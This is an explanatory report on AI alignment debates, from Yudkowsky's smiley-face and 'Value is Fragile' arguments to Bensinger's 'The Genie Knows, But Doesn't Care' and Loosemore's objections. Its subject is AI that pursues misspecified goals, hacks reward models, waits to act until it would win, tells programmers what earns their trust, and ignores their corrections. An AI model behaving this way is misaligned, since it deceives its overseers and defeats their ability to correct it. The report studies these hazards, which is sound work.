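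In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), Hibbard conceded that his idea was wrong, but for another reason. He said the AI would maximise its reward by altering people to make them easier to satisfy. He still thought the smiley-face argument was mistaken, but now also thought it was moot. Yudkowsky had described something very similar in the chapter, using an instruction programmers sometimes joke about called "Do What I Mean". If someone defined it as maximising the programmers' satisfaction with the code, he wrote, a superintelligence might rewrite their brains to make them as satisfied as possible.

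### The concept and its use as a goal

Yudkowsky saw a difficulty both in the concept a machine learns and in using that concept as a goal. A network with a faulty concept of smiling does little harm if it only sorts photographs, but even a perfect concept of smiling would be a terrible goal. In *Magical Categories*, he imagines that Hibbard succeeds in teaching an AI exactly which human expressions count as smiles. The AI behaves well while it is weak. When it becomes powerful, it tears off Hibbard's face, wires it into a permanent smile and starts making copies.

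The face-copying machine has not misclassified anything. Hibbard asked for smiles when he wanted people to be happy in ways they would approve of. A specification can therefore fail because the machine learns the wrong boundary for the concept its makers chose, or because its makers chose the wrong concept. These two errors are easy to confuse because both end in a galaxy full of faces.

The texts don't say that a superintelligence would fail to understand people. In the chapter, Yudkowsky imagines programmers who build an AI before Copernicus. He says the AI need not always believe that the Sun goes round the Earth, because a machine that reasons well can correct its makers' factual mistakes. He doesn't expect it to correct their mistakes about its goal in the same way. His 2003 message is even clearer, because the AI in it may hold back from replacing people until it calculates that it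 would win, and to plan like that it must be able to predict its makers quite well.

The classic texts do make a claim about how hard it is for a machine to learn values, as much of *Magical Categories* shows. Yudkowsky says that people underestimate how hard it is to infer a complex concept from training data. His claim is about getting one particular concept into the machine's goal, early in its life and from limited data. A superintelligence that later worked out what everyone had meant would therefore not be a counterexample, but a machine that understood human values very well while it was still weak enough to correct would count against the claim, at least in part.

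One sentence in the essay is also in tension with the view that motivation was always the hard part. Yudkowsky writes that novices see the problem as forcing an AI to do what people want when it would rather follow its own desires. He replies that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication", meaning conveying the boundaries of categories like "good", which this report calls specification. As with the Outcome Pump, he assumes that the AI will pursue whatever category it receives, and he worries that it will receive the wrong one.

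Even so, the learned rule differs from the goal given to the pump. The pump's user typed in his own bad goal and could have read it back, while the engineers in the 2008 texts never write rule B and may not know that it is there. The labels they chose are correct, but the machine still learns a goal that nobody intended.

### Learned preferences under pressure

Developers now train language models in a way that resembles Hibbard's plan. People choose which of two answers they prefer, and developers train a network, called a reward model, to predict those choices. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly with the reward model.

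Reward models provide a test of Yudkowsky's mechanism. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, describes the gap between how accurately a reward model predicts preferences on the answers it was trained on and on those the optimised model produces. For instance, a reward model may learn that people tend to prefer longer answers. Length may be a fair guide to which ordinary answers people prefer, but a very poor one once a language model has learned to pad its answers.

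*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) works through a small constructed case. A language model gives one of three answers, two of them with probability 0.49 each and a bad one with probability 0.02. The reward model is a good guide on the whole, since its scores rise with real quality on average, but it scores the bad answer highest. After optimisation, the probability of an answer z is

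π(z) ∝ π₀(z) × exp(r(z)/λ),

where π₀(z) is the original probability, r(z) is the reward, and a smaller λ means a harder push. This has the same form as the Outcome Pump's rule, with the exponential in place of the chance of avoiding a reset.

In an invented example, the two common answers receive rewards of 0.6 and 0.3, and the bad one receives 0.8. When λ is 1, the bad answer's probability rises only from 2 to 2.8 per cent. When λ is 0.05 it is 69 per cent, and when λ is 0.02 it is 99.9 per cent. Lowering λ increases the optimization pressure, so the same reward model goes from tolerable to disastrous.

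Experiments show the same pattern. Gao, Schulman and Hilton reported in 2023 that optimising against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower the score that a better reward model gives. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this happens both when developers retrain the language model and when they generate many answers and keep the one the imperfect model scores highest. The better reward model stood in for human judgement, so strictly the experiment shows only that one learned model's scores diverged from another's.

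Repairs help only to a point. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the one before. *PIRA* (2025), which proposes a new kind of reward model, reports that combining several reward models gives only partial protection. Developers can also keep the language model close to its original behaviour, which limits the damage but often leaves some of the model's potential unused.

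These findings support the mechanism in the 2008 texts much better than the galaxy of faces. Optimizing too hard against a reward model usually produces a worse chatbot. People can still judge its answers, so developers can notice the decline and go back to an earlier version. Yudkowsky's argument concerns a machine that has become too capable for anyone to do either.

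## "Value is Fragile" and the complexity of value (2009 to 2013)

The goals in the 2007 and 2008 examples, the distance of someone's mother from a building and the number of smiling faces, are crude and omit nearly everything people care about. The examples therefore leave open the possibility that a machine with slightly wrong values could still produce a fairly good future. If it filled the galaxy with people who were healthy, free and fond of one another but had no sense of humour, most of us would probably call that a success. In his essay *Value is Fragile* (January 2009), Yudkowsky considered goals that omit only one thing.

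His thesis is that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by a goal system that inherits, reliably and in detail, both human morals and our "metamorals", roughly the standards by which we revise our morals. He wrote that this statement relied on more of his earlier posts on the blog Overcoming Bias than any other statement did, about three-quarters of them. The essay therefore gives examples and a conclusion but leaves most of the argument to those posts.

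### One missing value

In "Value is Fragile," Yudkowsky imagines a mind with almost all of human value except boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. The mind replays the best experience it can find until the end of time, throughout the region of space it can reach. It makes no mistake by its own standard. If the best hour scores 100 and the next best scores 99, a mind that gives no credit for variety loses a point every time it chooses any other hour over the best one.

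In another example, the mind wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. Yudkowsky also describes the reverse, a machine that makes real discoveries but has no consciousness, so nobody enjoys them. He admits that he doesn't know whether such a machine is possible. He also limits the thesis, writing that "Not every single blow will shatter all value", but that more than one possible blow would do so on its own.

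Yudkowsky rejects the objection that any successful mind would have boredom because boredom is useful. He cites a standard trade-off in AI. A machine looking for the best option has to try unfamiliar ones for a while, but once it has learned enough, it usually does better by repeating the best one it has found. He argues that the human desire for a steady trickle of novelty is a particular product of evolution that we have come to value for its own sake. In the comments, he gives an evolved alien species a medium chance of sharing this desire and a paperclip maximiser a low chance.

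Yudkowsky opens with an imaginary critic who finds the thesis parochial and refuses to bind the future to the prejudices of "four-limbed Squishy Things". He replies that he would welcome a civilisation of strange beings whose pleasures and goals he couldn't understand. But the wish for such a civilisation is itself a human value, and a machine whose goal is to make paperclips has no reason to fulfil it. In the comments, he wrote that if the "targeting information" disappears, the good outcome does too.

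A commenter objected that people can sometimes recover lost information. The chess computer Deep Blue judged positions with a function of 8,000 parts, but someone who lost the function could build a replacement knowing only that the aim was to win. The commenter suggested that human values might also be details that serve some simpler aim. Another commenter replied that if Deep Blue had loved those 8,000 parts for their own sake, losing them would have been a disaster for it, even if it still won.

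The reply works well for values like friendship. Friendship may have evolved because it helped our ancestors reproduce, but few people would give up their friends for more copies of their genes. Still, the 2009 essay also depends on the claim that people value many things for their own sake and that no simple aim can replace them all.

### Complexity, fragility and orthogonality

That claim is called the complexity of value. Yudkowsky distinguishes it from the orthogonality thesis in Arbital's entry on the subject, which he last edited in April 2016, and treats fragility as one of the propositions that support it. Each of the three claims rules out a different reason for optimism about value loading.

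| Claim | What it says | The hope it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonality | Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal | A clever enough AI will become good by itself |
| Complexity | What people value has no short description | Programmers can write a good goal in a few lines |
| Fragility | Leaving out one part can make an optimised future nearly worthless | A rough copy of human values will do |

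Complexity and fragility can each occur without the other. If people valued a million unrelated pleasures, each worth a little, a full description of their values would be very long, but leaving out one pleasure would hardly matter. The combination of a safe is simple but fragile, because it is short and a single wrong digit makes it useless.

Orthogonality doesn't imply complexity either. If a program that pursued everything worthwhile were barely longer than one that made as many diamonds as possible, paperclip maximisers would still be possible, but building a good AI might not be very hard. Yudkowsky expects difficulty because niceness takes a lot of work to specify, and he explicitly denies that AIs have a natural desire to be nasty. He had already stated the complexity thesis in the title of a 2011 paper, *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*. A 2013 MIRI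 post on "five theses" argued that, because value is complex, making an AI friendly adds a lot to the difficulty of building one.

For evidence of complexity, the Arbital entry quotes the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures seem to value for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. People often try to shorten such lists by treating one item as a means to another. Freedom, for example, tends to make people happier, so a weak machine that maximised happiness might give them a little more freedom. But Yudkowsky thinks a powerful machine would find a more effective way to maximise it, such as creating a vast number of brains set to maximum happiness, so the items seem to reduce to one another only when optimisation is weak.

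He also argues by counting that most strings of 1,000 bytes have no shorter description. He writes that fewer than 1 in 1,024 can be compressed to 990 bytes, which greatly understates his case. A byte has 256 possible values, so there are about 256¹⁰, or 10²⁴, times as many strings of 1,000 bytes as strings of up to 990 bytes. At most about one in 10²⁴ can have a description that short.

Evolution produced human values, and its basic rules are fairly simple, so a program of very few bytes might be able to pick those values out. Yudkowsky considers one that reruns whole evolutionary histories, discarding a hundred billion intelligent species until it finds one like ours. He excludes it because it would need an unrealistic amount of computing power and would do terrible things to the discarded species. His claim that value is complex is therefore about the goals programmers could acceptably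 and knowingly write.

The entry also contrasts values with factual reasoning. Natural selection favoured people who could find fruit and avoid poisonous snakes, yet their descendants worked out general relativity. Yudkowsky explains that this was possible because a few principles, such as preferring simple hypotheses that fit the evidence, apply to all factual questions. He thinks no similar set of principles underlies values, so an AI that learns to act well in three kinds of situation may act badly in a fourth.

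### How much one error costs

In the same entry, Yudkowsky describes a complete 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness. He writes that an AI with only 950 of those bytes may produce none of the value rather than 95 per cent of it. The outcome depends on how the parts of value combine.

An invented example shows why. Suppose people have ten values, and an outcome satisfies each of them to some degree v between 0 and 1. The total might be an average or a product:

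V = (v₁ + … + v₁₀) / 10, or V = v₁ × … × v₁₀.

An AI that has only nine of the ten values satisfies those nine completely. The missing value may fall only to 0.8 if the AI optimises gently, but it falls to 0 if the AI optimises hard, because the AI then takes every resource that value needed.

| | Values add up | Values multiply |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle optimisation | 0.98 | 0.8 |
| Hard optimisation | 0.9 | 0 |

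Human values probably combine through both multiplication and addition. Friendship and pleasure may be worth nothing if nobody is conscious, so consciousness seems to multiply the other values. A sense of humour seems more like one term in a sum. If consciousness multiplied the average of nine other values, removing consciousness would reduce the total to zero, while removing one of the nine would reduce it by a ninth. This fits Yudkowsky's remark that only some single losses would destroy all value.

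Wei Dai relied on the same distinction in *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* (2010). He suspected that a galaxy's resources would easily satisfy most human desires, and that having more would help satisfy only a few. If so, an AI with just those few values might give us almost everything we want, and programmers might be able to write them by hand. He warned that this assumes total value is the sum of the separate values. The AI would also need any value that multiplied the others.

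### Could value be simple after all?

The philosopher Toby Ord challenged the confidence behind the complexity thesis in a comment on *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*. Morality can inherit human complexity if it depends on what humans happen to be like, but if moral truth is a fundamental part of reality, simplicity counts in favour of a moral theory, as it does in physics. Ord cited a large survey in which 56.3 per cent of philosophers accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are moral facts, and 27.7 per cent towards anti-realism. He thought it hard for a non-expert to reach even 50 per cent confidence in anti-realism, whereas people on the forum typically expressed about 98 per cent.

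One commenter found that the gap was much smaller among specialists in the foundations of ethics, at 42.5 to 38.2 per cent. Ord answered that this changed little, because 95 per cent confidence would require something like 80 per cent of experts to favour anti-realism. Yudkowsky replied that moral claims can be true, since they are about things like fairness, freedom and the preservation of life, but that most possible minds would have no interest in them. Another participant, Roko, asked what use it would be for a paperclip maximiser to agree that it ought to respect human rights if it had no desire to.

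These replies defend orthogonality better than they defend complexity. If moral truth were simple, an AI might still ignore it, but programmers who knew it could state it briefly and make it the AI's goal. In the Arbital entry, Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can definitely establish complexity without first settling what morality is. Ord's objection leaves open a possible shortcut, though programmers would have to find a simple moral theory and be right about it.

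### Learned values and small errors

In 2019, Katja Grace questioned both the complexity and the fragility of value. She doubted that real errors would resemble those in Yudkowsky's examples, where someone writes a description of value and forgets boredom or consciousness. She compared this to describing a face and forgetting that faces have nostrils. A machine-learning system makes a different kind of error, because its concept of a face is imperfect but she would probably still find it very face-like most of the time.

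A comparison Yudkowsky makes in the Arbital entry gives her some support. He writes that a definition of worthwhile happiness would be at least as hard to code by hand as a rule for recognising cats in pictures, which he calls impossible. Programs now recognise cats very well because they learned from pictures, so a concept can be too complex to write down and still be learnable.

If the errors of a learned concept are small everywhere, hard optimisation does little harm. Let U be the true value of an outcome, let U′ be the learned score, and suppose they never differ by more than ε. If x* is the best outcome and x′ is the one the AI chooses, then

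U(x′) ≥ U′(x′) − ε ≥ U′(x*) − ε ≥ U(x*) − 2ε.

If an AI scores outcomes from 0 to 100 and no score is wrong by more than 3 points, the outcome it scores highest is at most 6 points worse than the best one available, however hard it searches. But a small change to the text of a definition can cause a much larger error. Removing 50 bytes that mention consciousness can change the scores of some outcomes by 100 points. Value is therefore fragile only if some errors are large, and Grace's argument holds only if learned concepts have no large errors among the outcomes the AI will find.

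Tests on ordinary cases can't establish that. One reply to Grace cites attempts to find the image that most strongly activates part of an image-recognition network. The search usually produced noise and meaningless patterns rather than a perfect example of anything. The network's concept worked well enough on photographs but failed on the images that activated it most, much like the reward models that favour padded answers.

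Grace also doubted that people would have only one chance. The world already contains corporations and other agents whose goals are somewhat wrong, and laws and social pressure restrain them. If AI gains influence slowly, she argued, the outcome depends on how fast people can correct its errors compared with how fast its power grows. A slow rise would make a flawed goal much less dangerous for a long time, but it wouldn't show that the goal was good enough to leave uncorrected.

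### The formal argument for fragility

In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Joe Carlsmith looks for a formal argument that small errors ruin everything. The closest he finds is a version of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes a worse guide when people optimise for it. The true score and a slightly wrong one may agree closely over the outcomes people normally consider. A powerful optimiser searches a far larger space, where the two scores stop agreeing. The outcome that ranks highest on the wrong score is then no better, by the true score, than one picked at random.

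Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two scores agree on 100 familiar futures and are unrelated on a million unfamiliar ones. If each future is equally likely to be the one the wrong score ranks highest, the highest-scoring future will be unfamiliar 99.99 per cent of the time. If only one unfamiliar future in a thousand is good, the AI has about a 0.1 per cent chance of choosing a good one. An AI that considered only the familiar futures would choose the best of them.

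The example's conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that the scores become completely unrelated. Carlsmith says that the argument isn't conclusive and that its defenders need to explain when and why the agreement breaks down.

Carlsmith also worries that the argument proves too much. People's values differ slightly, so it would seem to make most people dangerous to each other too. Some of his friends see nothing wrong with repeating the best experience for ever, or with living among illusions. By the standard of *Value is Fragile*, their ideal futures would be worthless. Two people who wanted to maximise pleasure might disagree slightly about which pleasure was best, and each would then fill the universe with something the other thought pointless.

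One possible answer is that people would come to agree if they thought for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. He thinks plenty of people would do far better than a paperclip maximiser if they had total power, which suggests that some differences in values are survivable. People also rarely have to test this, because no one person has ever controlled everything. Much of the danger in the fragility argument comes from giving a single agent that much control and assuming it will use all of it.

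### What has to be complex

The complexity in these texts is mainly in the AI's goal, since the Arbital entry places the information in the AI's preferences. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky imagines someone asking whether a superintelligence would notice that its utility function was wrong and rewrite it. He answers that human values won't appear from nowhere to overrule a paperclip maximiser. His answer applies even if the machine understands boredom and consciousness.

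In the Arbital entry, Yudkowsky warns that we should be suspicious if an AI seems to produce correct moral answers from nowhere, because it has more likely learned to say whatever makes its programmers trust it. Such an AI would be good at predicting what people approve of while pursuing something else.

His wording isn't always so clear. When he describes the definition with 50 bytes missing, he writes that the AI "understood" everything about a good life except the need for someone conscious to live it, although the example is about what the AI pursues. He also imagines a conversation in which an AI that doesn't yet know what people want tries to learn what worthwhile happiness is. It proposes a universe of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards, then a brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, then a person living in a simulation. Yudkowsky calls this "a very bad example" that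 may still provide an important intuition, but a reader could easily conclude that the machine's problem was a lack of knowledge.

In a later passage that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky returns to his 2008 point that a machine can correct its false beliefs without correcting its goal, because reality "hits back" only at the beliefs. So even if human values are as complex to learn about as they are to have as a goal, a machine that gets better at prediction will learn what they are but won't necessarily adopt them.

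Yudkowsky summarizes the thesis as saying that AI preferences have no solution that is both simple and "non-meta", meaning one that states directly what is good. Programmers could still avoid writing out all that complexity themselves by giving the AI a goal that only pointed to human values, as the photograph pointed to the mother. Such a goal could be much shorter, but the reference would be its fragile part, as it was in Hibbard's plan to reward agreement with people. Barnett, however, later used complexity mainly as a point about how hard it is to specify values.

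## Bensinger's "The genie knows, but doesn't care" (2013)

Rob Bensinger's LessWrong essay *The Genie Knows, But Doesn't Care* (2013) explains why it isn't enough to tell a superintelligence to do what people mean, even though it would surely know what they meant. Programmers might try this if human values are too complex to write down. People now quote the essay's title as a summary of MIRI's position.

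Bensinger begins with a man who summons a superintelligence and wishes for his values to be fulfilled. The man ends up in a heap of ashes, reasoning that this can't have happened. A machine too stupid to understand him or too weak to help him wouldn't be a superintelligence, and nobody built it to hate him, so he concludes that the world is safe. He has overlooked the possibility that the machine understands the wish and could grant it, but doesn't care what he meant.

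### Loosemore's objection

Bensinger was answering Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher at Wells College. Loosemore objected to a scenario in which an AI whose goal is to maximise human pleasure puts everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. In a passage Bensinger quotes, Loosemore argues that a machine unable to tell pleasure from a dopamine drip would be just as confused about everything else. It wouldn't know that a million amps would burn out its circuits, or which end of a gun to point at its enemy. If it had been so confused throughout its development, "it would never have become powerful in the first place".

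Loosemore thinks a machine needs the same grasp of subtle distinctions to become powerful as it does to understand that people don't want the dopamine drip. This argument doesn't assume that clever machines are kind. Like Hibbard, he thinks the disaster could happen only if a machine were both extremely competent and hopelessly confused.

Bensinger accepts most of this. He agrees that a sufficiently intelligent AI could predict our behaviour precisely, perhaps by modelling our beliefs and intentions much as we model each other's. But he denies that the AI would have to be confused to cause the disaster. He writes that superintelligence implies only that "the genie's map can compass your true values". The map is the machine's picture of the world, and a machine could put people on the drip even if that picture accurately showed that they would hate the idea.

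### Three ways to give an AI our values

Another objector Bensinger quotes suggests that if the AI knows what its makers really mean, they can simply program it to "make paperclips in the way that I mean". Bensinger compares this plan with two others, which differ in what the programmers have to solve before they switch the machine on.

| Solved in advance | What the programmers build | What the AI works out later |
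|---|---|---|
| Meaning in general | A machine that follows the real meaning of instructions, which they then tell to satisfy their preferences | What the instruction means, and so what they prefer |
| Preference in general | A machine that finds out what people prefer and satisfies it | What people prefer |
| Human preferences | A machine with those preferences written in | Only how to satisfy them |

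The owner of the cleaning robot could build a machine that understands English and tell it to clean as she would like. She could instead give it a method for inferring her preferences from her behaviour, or write out a score for every state of the flat. Talking to it sounds by far the easiest. Bensinger has seven objections to relying on it:

1. The programmers have to write the code that understands them. They can't begin by telling the seed AI to start understanding what they mean, because it may not understand that sentence.
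2. Meaning may not be a single problem. Brains may encode different kinds of thought so differently that the programmers face ten thousand separate problems.
3. Solving meaning may require solving preference. The AI may need a detailed account of our values before it can apply a word like "friendly" to new situations, so the plan would add a step without saving any work.
4. Even if the two problems are separate, meaning may be the harder one. Language evolved recently, and it may vary more between people than values do or depend more on culture.
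5. Even if meaning is easier than preference, it may still be extraordinarily hard. No simple set of conditions captures what a sentence means, and people's concepts are vague and change over time.
6. An AI can understand a command and still carry it out badly, because the "do" in "do what you're told" leaves a lot of room.
7. Nobody can ask a superintelligence what code to write in order to build it.

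Bensinger concludes that linguistic competence isn't clearly the right target, and that it was neither easy nor solved in 2013. He doesn't claim that programming preferences directly is certainly the better plan.

His doubts that AI could easily learn to understand meaning have held up poorly. Language models learned from huge amounts of text to interpret ordinary sentences, without anyone first producing a general theory of meaning. Barnett quotes Bensinger later admitting that he and Yudkowsky hadn't predicted such language ability so early, before AI could match people in general science.

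The objection about carrying out commands has held up better. If the owner tells her robot to have the flat clean by six, it may understand every word and still have to decide whether to wake the baby with the vacuum cleaner, or whether to lock out a guest with muddy shoes. A considerate cleaner would decide based on what the owner cares about, but the robot will do so only if its goal leads it to.

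### The seed comes before the superintelligence

The essay centres on the last objection on the list. Bensinger thinks people miss it because they use "AI" for both the program that people write and the superintelligence it becomes.

Bensinger argues that programmers write a seed AI's utility function before they fully understand human values. The seed AI then improves itself, and at each step it uses that function to judge which changes count as improvements. The resulting superintelligence understands human values better than its programmers do, but it still acts on the function they wrote before that understanding was available.

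The programmers might plan for this by telling the seed to drop its original values and become friendly once it is clever enough to understand friendliness, but someone has to code that instruction too. Bensinger spells "friendliness theory" as "frend-lee-ness thee-ree" to suggest how little the phrase would convey to a program without the concept. The programmers would have to supply criteria for recognising friendliness, and he warns that if one of them is slightly off, "we lose the world".

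Suppose the programmers define the friendly theory as whichever one a panel of ten philosophers would endorse after a year's study. The mature AI would know that the programmers had hoped for wise judgement. But a theory the panel endorsed after a year of brilliantly misleading lectures would satisfy the definition just as well, and the AI follows that definition when it rewrites itself.

Bensinger accepts that programmers might find code that makes an AI care about what they truly intend. He says they would then have solved the friendliness problem, not avoided it. This is fair, although a goal that only pointed to their intentions might still be much shorter than a full description of their values.

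Bensinger also argues that a seed AI could become powerful before anyone knows how to make it friendly. Far more people were working on intelligence than on friendliness, and intelligence is useful for almost any goal. He thinks intelligence is also easier to reach by small steps. A program slightly better than people at improving programs can build on its own gains and learn from its failures. A half-good machine that edits its own morals has no such guide, so he thinks it is at least as likely to become 40 per cent good as 60 per cent good. The seed only has to be a good programmer to become powerful, and that skill wouldn't make it a good moral philosopher.

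One commenter suggested keeping the superintelligence in a sealed box and asking it how to build a friendly AI. Another replied that a machine able to answer could also predict what people would do with the answer, so it would give whatever advice served its own goal. The first commenter said that people wouldn't have to trust the advice if they could check it. Checking works well for a mathematical proof, because mathematicians know what a correct proof has to do. To check a design for a friendly AI, people would need to know what counts as friendly, though they might still spot some of the worst designs.

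The argument from timing is strongest if a machine learns to understand people only when it is already too powerful to correct. Barnett suspects that MIRI expected this, and thought AI would learn to understand language just before it reached human level, too late for that understanding to help with alignment. If the understanding comes earlier, Davis's proposal to build on it looks more promising, though programmers still have to find a way to make the machine's goals follow from it.

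### No one inside to read the instructions

Bensinger presents his essay as a follow-up to several of Yudkowsky's, including *Ghosts in the Machine* (2008). There, Yudkowsky describes beginners who program as if someone inside the computer were reading their code. One student wrote polite explanations between the lines of his program because he didn't see how else the computer would know what he wanted.

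Another student had written a shopping program that printed nothing but zeros. It asked for the number and price of some apples and carrots, printed the totals, and only then calculated them. The student thought the right order was obvious and that the computer should rearrange the lines.

With three apples at $2 each and four carrots at $1 each, the grand total should be $10. If the student only moved the printing to the end, the program would print 6 for the apples, 4 for the carrots and 0 for the grand total, because it adds the two subtotals before calculating either of them. Any shopkeeper could see the mistake, but nothing in the program compares its steps with what the student wanted.

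Yudkowsky thinks people imagine AI in the same way, as a ghost that looks over its instructions and decides how to follow them. He gives much the same answer he gave Hibbard: "The program is the AI." A friendly AI's conscience would be the program that makes its decisions, not something added to restrain a selfish machine. This doesn't require programmers to write every decision themselves. Deep Blue made better chess moves than its makers could have, but each move still followed from the code they wrote and the positions it was given.

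Loosemore expects the AI to notice that the drip isn't what anyone intended and to stop. According to Yudkowsky, it will stop only if someone has programmed it to stop when it notices such a thing.

A later post, *Are there really no ghosts in the machine?*, objects that Yudkowsky ignores machine learning. It argues that researchers no longer design an AI from scratch but write a seed program that learns and alters itself. A commenter replied that Yudkowsky's point counts against using machine learning to build a friendly AI, because people understand a program with learned parameters even less than they understand the program alone.

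The objection has some merit, because Yudkowsky's examples leave out the possibility that training produces an interpreter nobody wrote by hand. A trained network still has no ghost in his sense, since it does only what its code and weights make it do. But if a student gives the shopping program to a language model today, the model will probably put the lines in the right order, because it can infer what the program is for. Yudkowsky wrote that the instructions are the only ghost "at least at boot time". After training, a machine may be very good at interpreting people's intentions, but whether it acts on them depends on what else the training produced.

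### Two claims in one essay

Bensinger makes one claim about the finished machine and another about the people who write the seed.

Bensinger says that the finished machine will understand us and be unmoved. It will be able to simulate its programmers well enough to know that they would wish they had written the seed differently. It will then "just shrug" and go on turning the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes ours, into paperclips. He also says it could make itself friendly if it wanted to. He clearly did not expect a superintelligence to be ignorant of human values.

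Bensinger claims that the programmers don't yet know what should motivate the machine. If they can't pinpoint friendliness in enough detail, he writes, "we can't program the AI to care" about it.

Bensinger says very little about a third possibility, that the programmers might write exactly the right goal and the machine might still pursue something else. He thinks "building stable preferences" from a solution to the preference problem would clearly produce a friendly AI. The word "stable" implies that engineers must still ensure the goal survives the machine's changes to itself, but he assumes that the machine starts with the goal they write.

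### Barnett's reading and the misleading title

Barnett reads the essay as a warning about a machine that "will care too much about the utility function you gave it". On this reading, the genie pursues its given goal exactly and doesn't care about the intention behind it. He relies on the passages where Bensinger describes the programmers' imperfect understanding and says that no ghost will interpret their code kindly.

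Those passages support him, since the superintelligence keeps the utility function its makers gave it. His reading fits the opening story less well, because the man in the ashes only spoke to a genie that someone else had built. Bensinger says that if such a machine followed spoken commands at all, it would do so in whatever way best suited its own values. It might ignore a request that it understood perfectly.

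The word "instructions" can therefore mean either what people program into the genie or what they tell it afterwards. Barnett is right that the genie follows its code. People who remember a genie that disregards its master are also right, because following its code can lead it to ignore a spoken request.

A commenter under Barnett's essay complained that if Barnett's reading of Bensinger is right, "the title was pretty misleading". The commenter thought that even on that reading, Bensinger's essay proved little because it assumes a hand-written utility function, so "doesn't care" should have been "might not care". According to the commenter, Bensinger showed only that an AI could misread human values by taking them too literally, but wanted people to believe that it very probably would.

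The title is accurate if "care" means caring about what people meant, which is how Bensinger first uses the word. Bensinger doesn't argue here that a machine would reject a good goal its makers had given it. That would be a different failure, though someone who knows only the title could easily imagine it.

### The doctrine of logical infallibility

Loosemore thought Bensinger had answered an argument he hadn't made, and he restated his own. In his argument, an AI describes the results its goal code is supposed to produce, and people agree that they want those results. Later, the same code recommends an action that violates every part of the description. Loosemore thought any sensible design would check for this by having the goal code compare each plan with the description and shut down if they conflicted.

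One commenter objected that this story assumes the machine already has the goal that people described. If it had a different goal that happened to produce the same behaviour until then, the shocking action would be consistent with that goal. Another commenter doubted that the check could work without human values built into it. Every new plan differs from a description in some way, so a strict check would shut the machine down whenever it tried anything new, and a loose one would miss conflicts that matter to people.

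Loosemore developed his case in a workshop paper, *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), and in a longer version posted to LessWrong in 2015, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*. He argued that MIRI was worrying about one kind of machine, which he called Canonical Logical AI. Its symbols have clear meanings, it reasons by explicit rules, and it maximises an expected utility function. He preferred an approach he called swarm relaxation, in which many small elements keep adjusting until they satisfy as many weak constraints on one another as they can. Such a system's goals would be spread through the same network as its thoughts, so no single faulty line of code could ruin them. He considered the world's roughly seven billion people to be swarm relaxation intelligences, and said that no logical AI had reached the human level.

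His main charge was that MIRI's scenarios depend on a "doctrine of logical infallibility". The argument runs as follows:

1. A superintelligence would know that its own reasoning can fail, because its concepts have blurred edges, its probabilities can be wrong, and it has to cut its searches short.
2. Its programmers tell it that the dopamine plan conflicts with their intentions and must come from a design error.
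3. It carries on regardless, so it must be treating its conclusions as beyond doubt.
4. No coherent mind could know that it is fallible and act as if it weren't.

Loosemore concluded that such a machine would either never become superintelligent or would notice the contradiction and redesign itself along the lines of swarm relaxation. He cited as support Muehlhauser and Helm's remark that their Golem Genie recognises only precise rules. He also reported that Omohundro told him at the workshop that he agreed the doctrine was implicit in the machines Omohundro had been describing. Loosemore's account seems to be the only record of that conversation.

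### Mistaken beliefs and mistaken goals

In reply to Loosemore, the LessWrong user Furcas agreed that the doctrine would be crazy but denied that Yudkowsky or Muehlhauser believed it. In Furcas's account, the AI listens to the programmers and accepts that they now regard its goal as a mistake. It keeps pursuing the goal because nobody programmed it to want what the programmers want.

Another commenter imagined programmers who try to capture benevolence in a rule called B001, and an AI that realises they would have preferred a different rule, B002. The commenter asked why an AI that maximises B001 would then switch to B002. Loosemore's argument needs an answer, because Bostrom had already explained why an agent would usually keep its goal.

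An example with invented numbers illustrates the difference. Suppose an AI can impose the drip or help people in ordinary ways, and its makers meant either "maximise pleasure" or "give people lives they would choose".

| What the makers meant | Score for the drip | Score for ordinary help |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise pleasure | 100 | 60 |
| Lives people would choose | 0 | 80 |

Let q be the probability the AI assigns to the second meaning. If its goal is to do whatever its makers meant, the expected scores are

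drip = 100(1 − q), ordinary help = 60(1 − q) + 80q = 60 + 20q.

When q is 0.1, the drip scores 90 and ordinary help scores 62, so the AI plans the drip. When the makers protest, q rises to 0.99 and the scores become 1 and 79.8, so the AI switches to ordinary help, as Loosemore expects. But if the makers had given the AI the goal of maximising pleasure, the drip would score 100 and ordinary help 60 whatever the value of q. The AI would learn just as much from the protest and accept that it could be wrong about any fact in the world, but nothing it learned would affect its goal.

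Loosemore told his critics that the doctrine was just a label for the behaviour in MIRI's scenarios. Asked whether MIRI thought the danger came from AIs that believe themselves infallible, he said no. That concession undoes most of his argument, because the supposed contradiction arises only in a machine that believes it can't be wrong. A machine that knows its makers chose the wrong goal, and pursues that goal anyway, holds no contradictory beliefs and has no logical reason to redesign itself.

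### Checking with people first

Loosemore's argument about checking code, which would make an AI consult people before acting, is stronger. Yudkowsky had warned that an AI meant to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains until they were satisfied. Loosemore asks why an AI with checking code would do this before asking permission. Yudkowsky's example doesn't answer the question, because an AI that maximises satisfaction isn't required to ask first. Loosemore is describing a different design, in which getting permission takes priority over efficiency.

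In the discussion of the 2015 version, he explained how it might work. The AI would check whether a plan gives people a choice or forces something on them. If it involves force, the AI would consult everyone affected and drop the plan if anyone objected. If even experts couldn't understand the plan, people could refuse it as a precaution.

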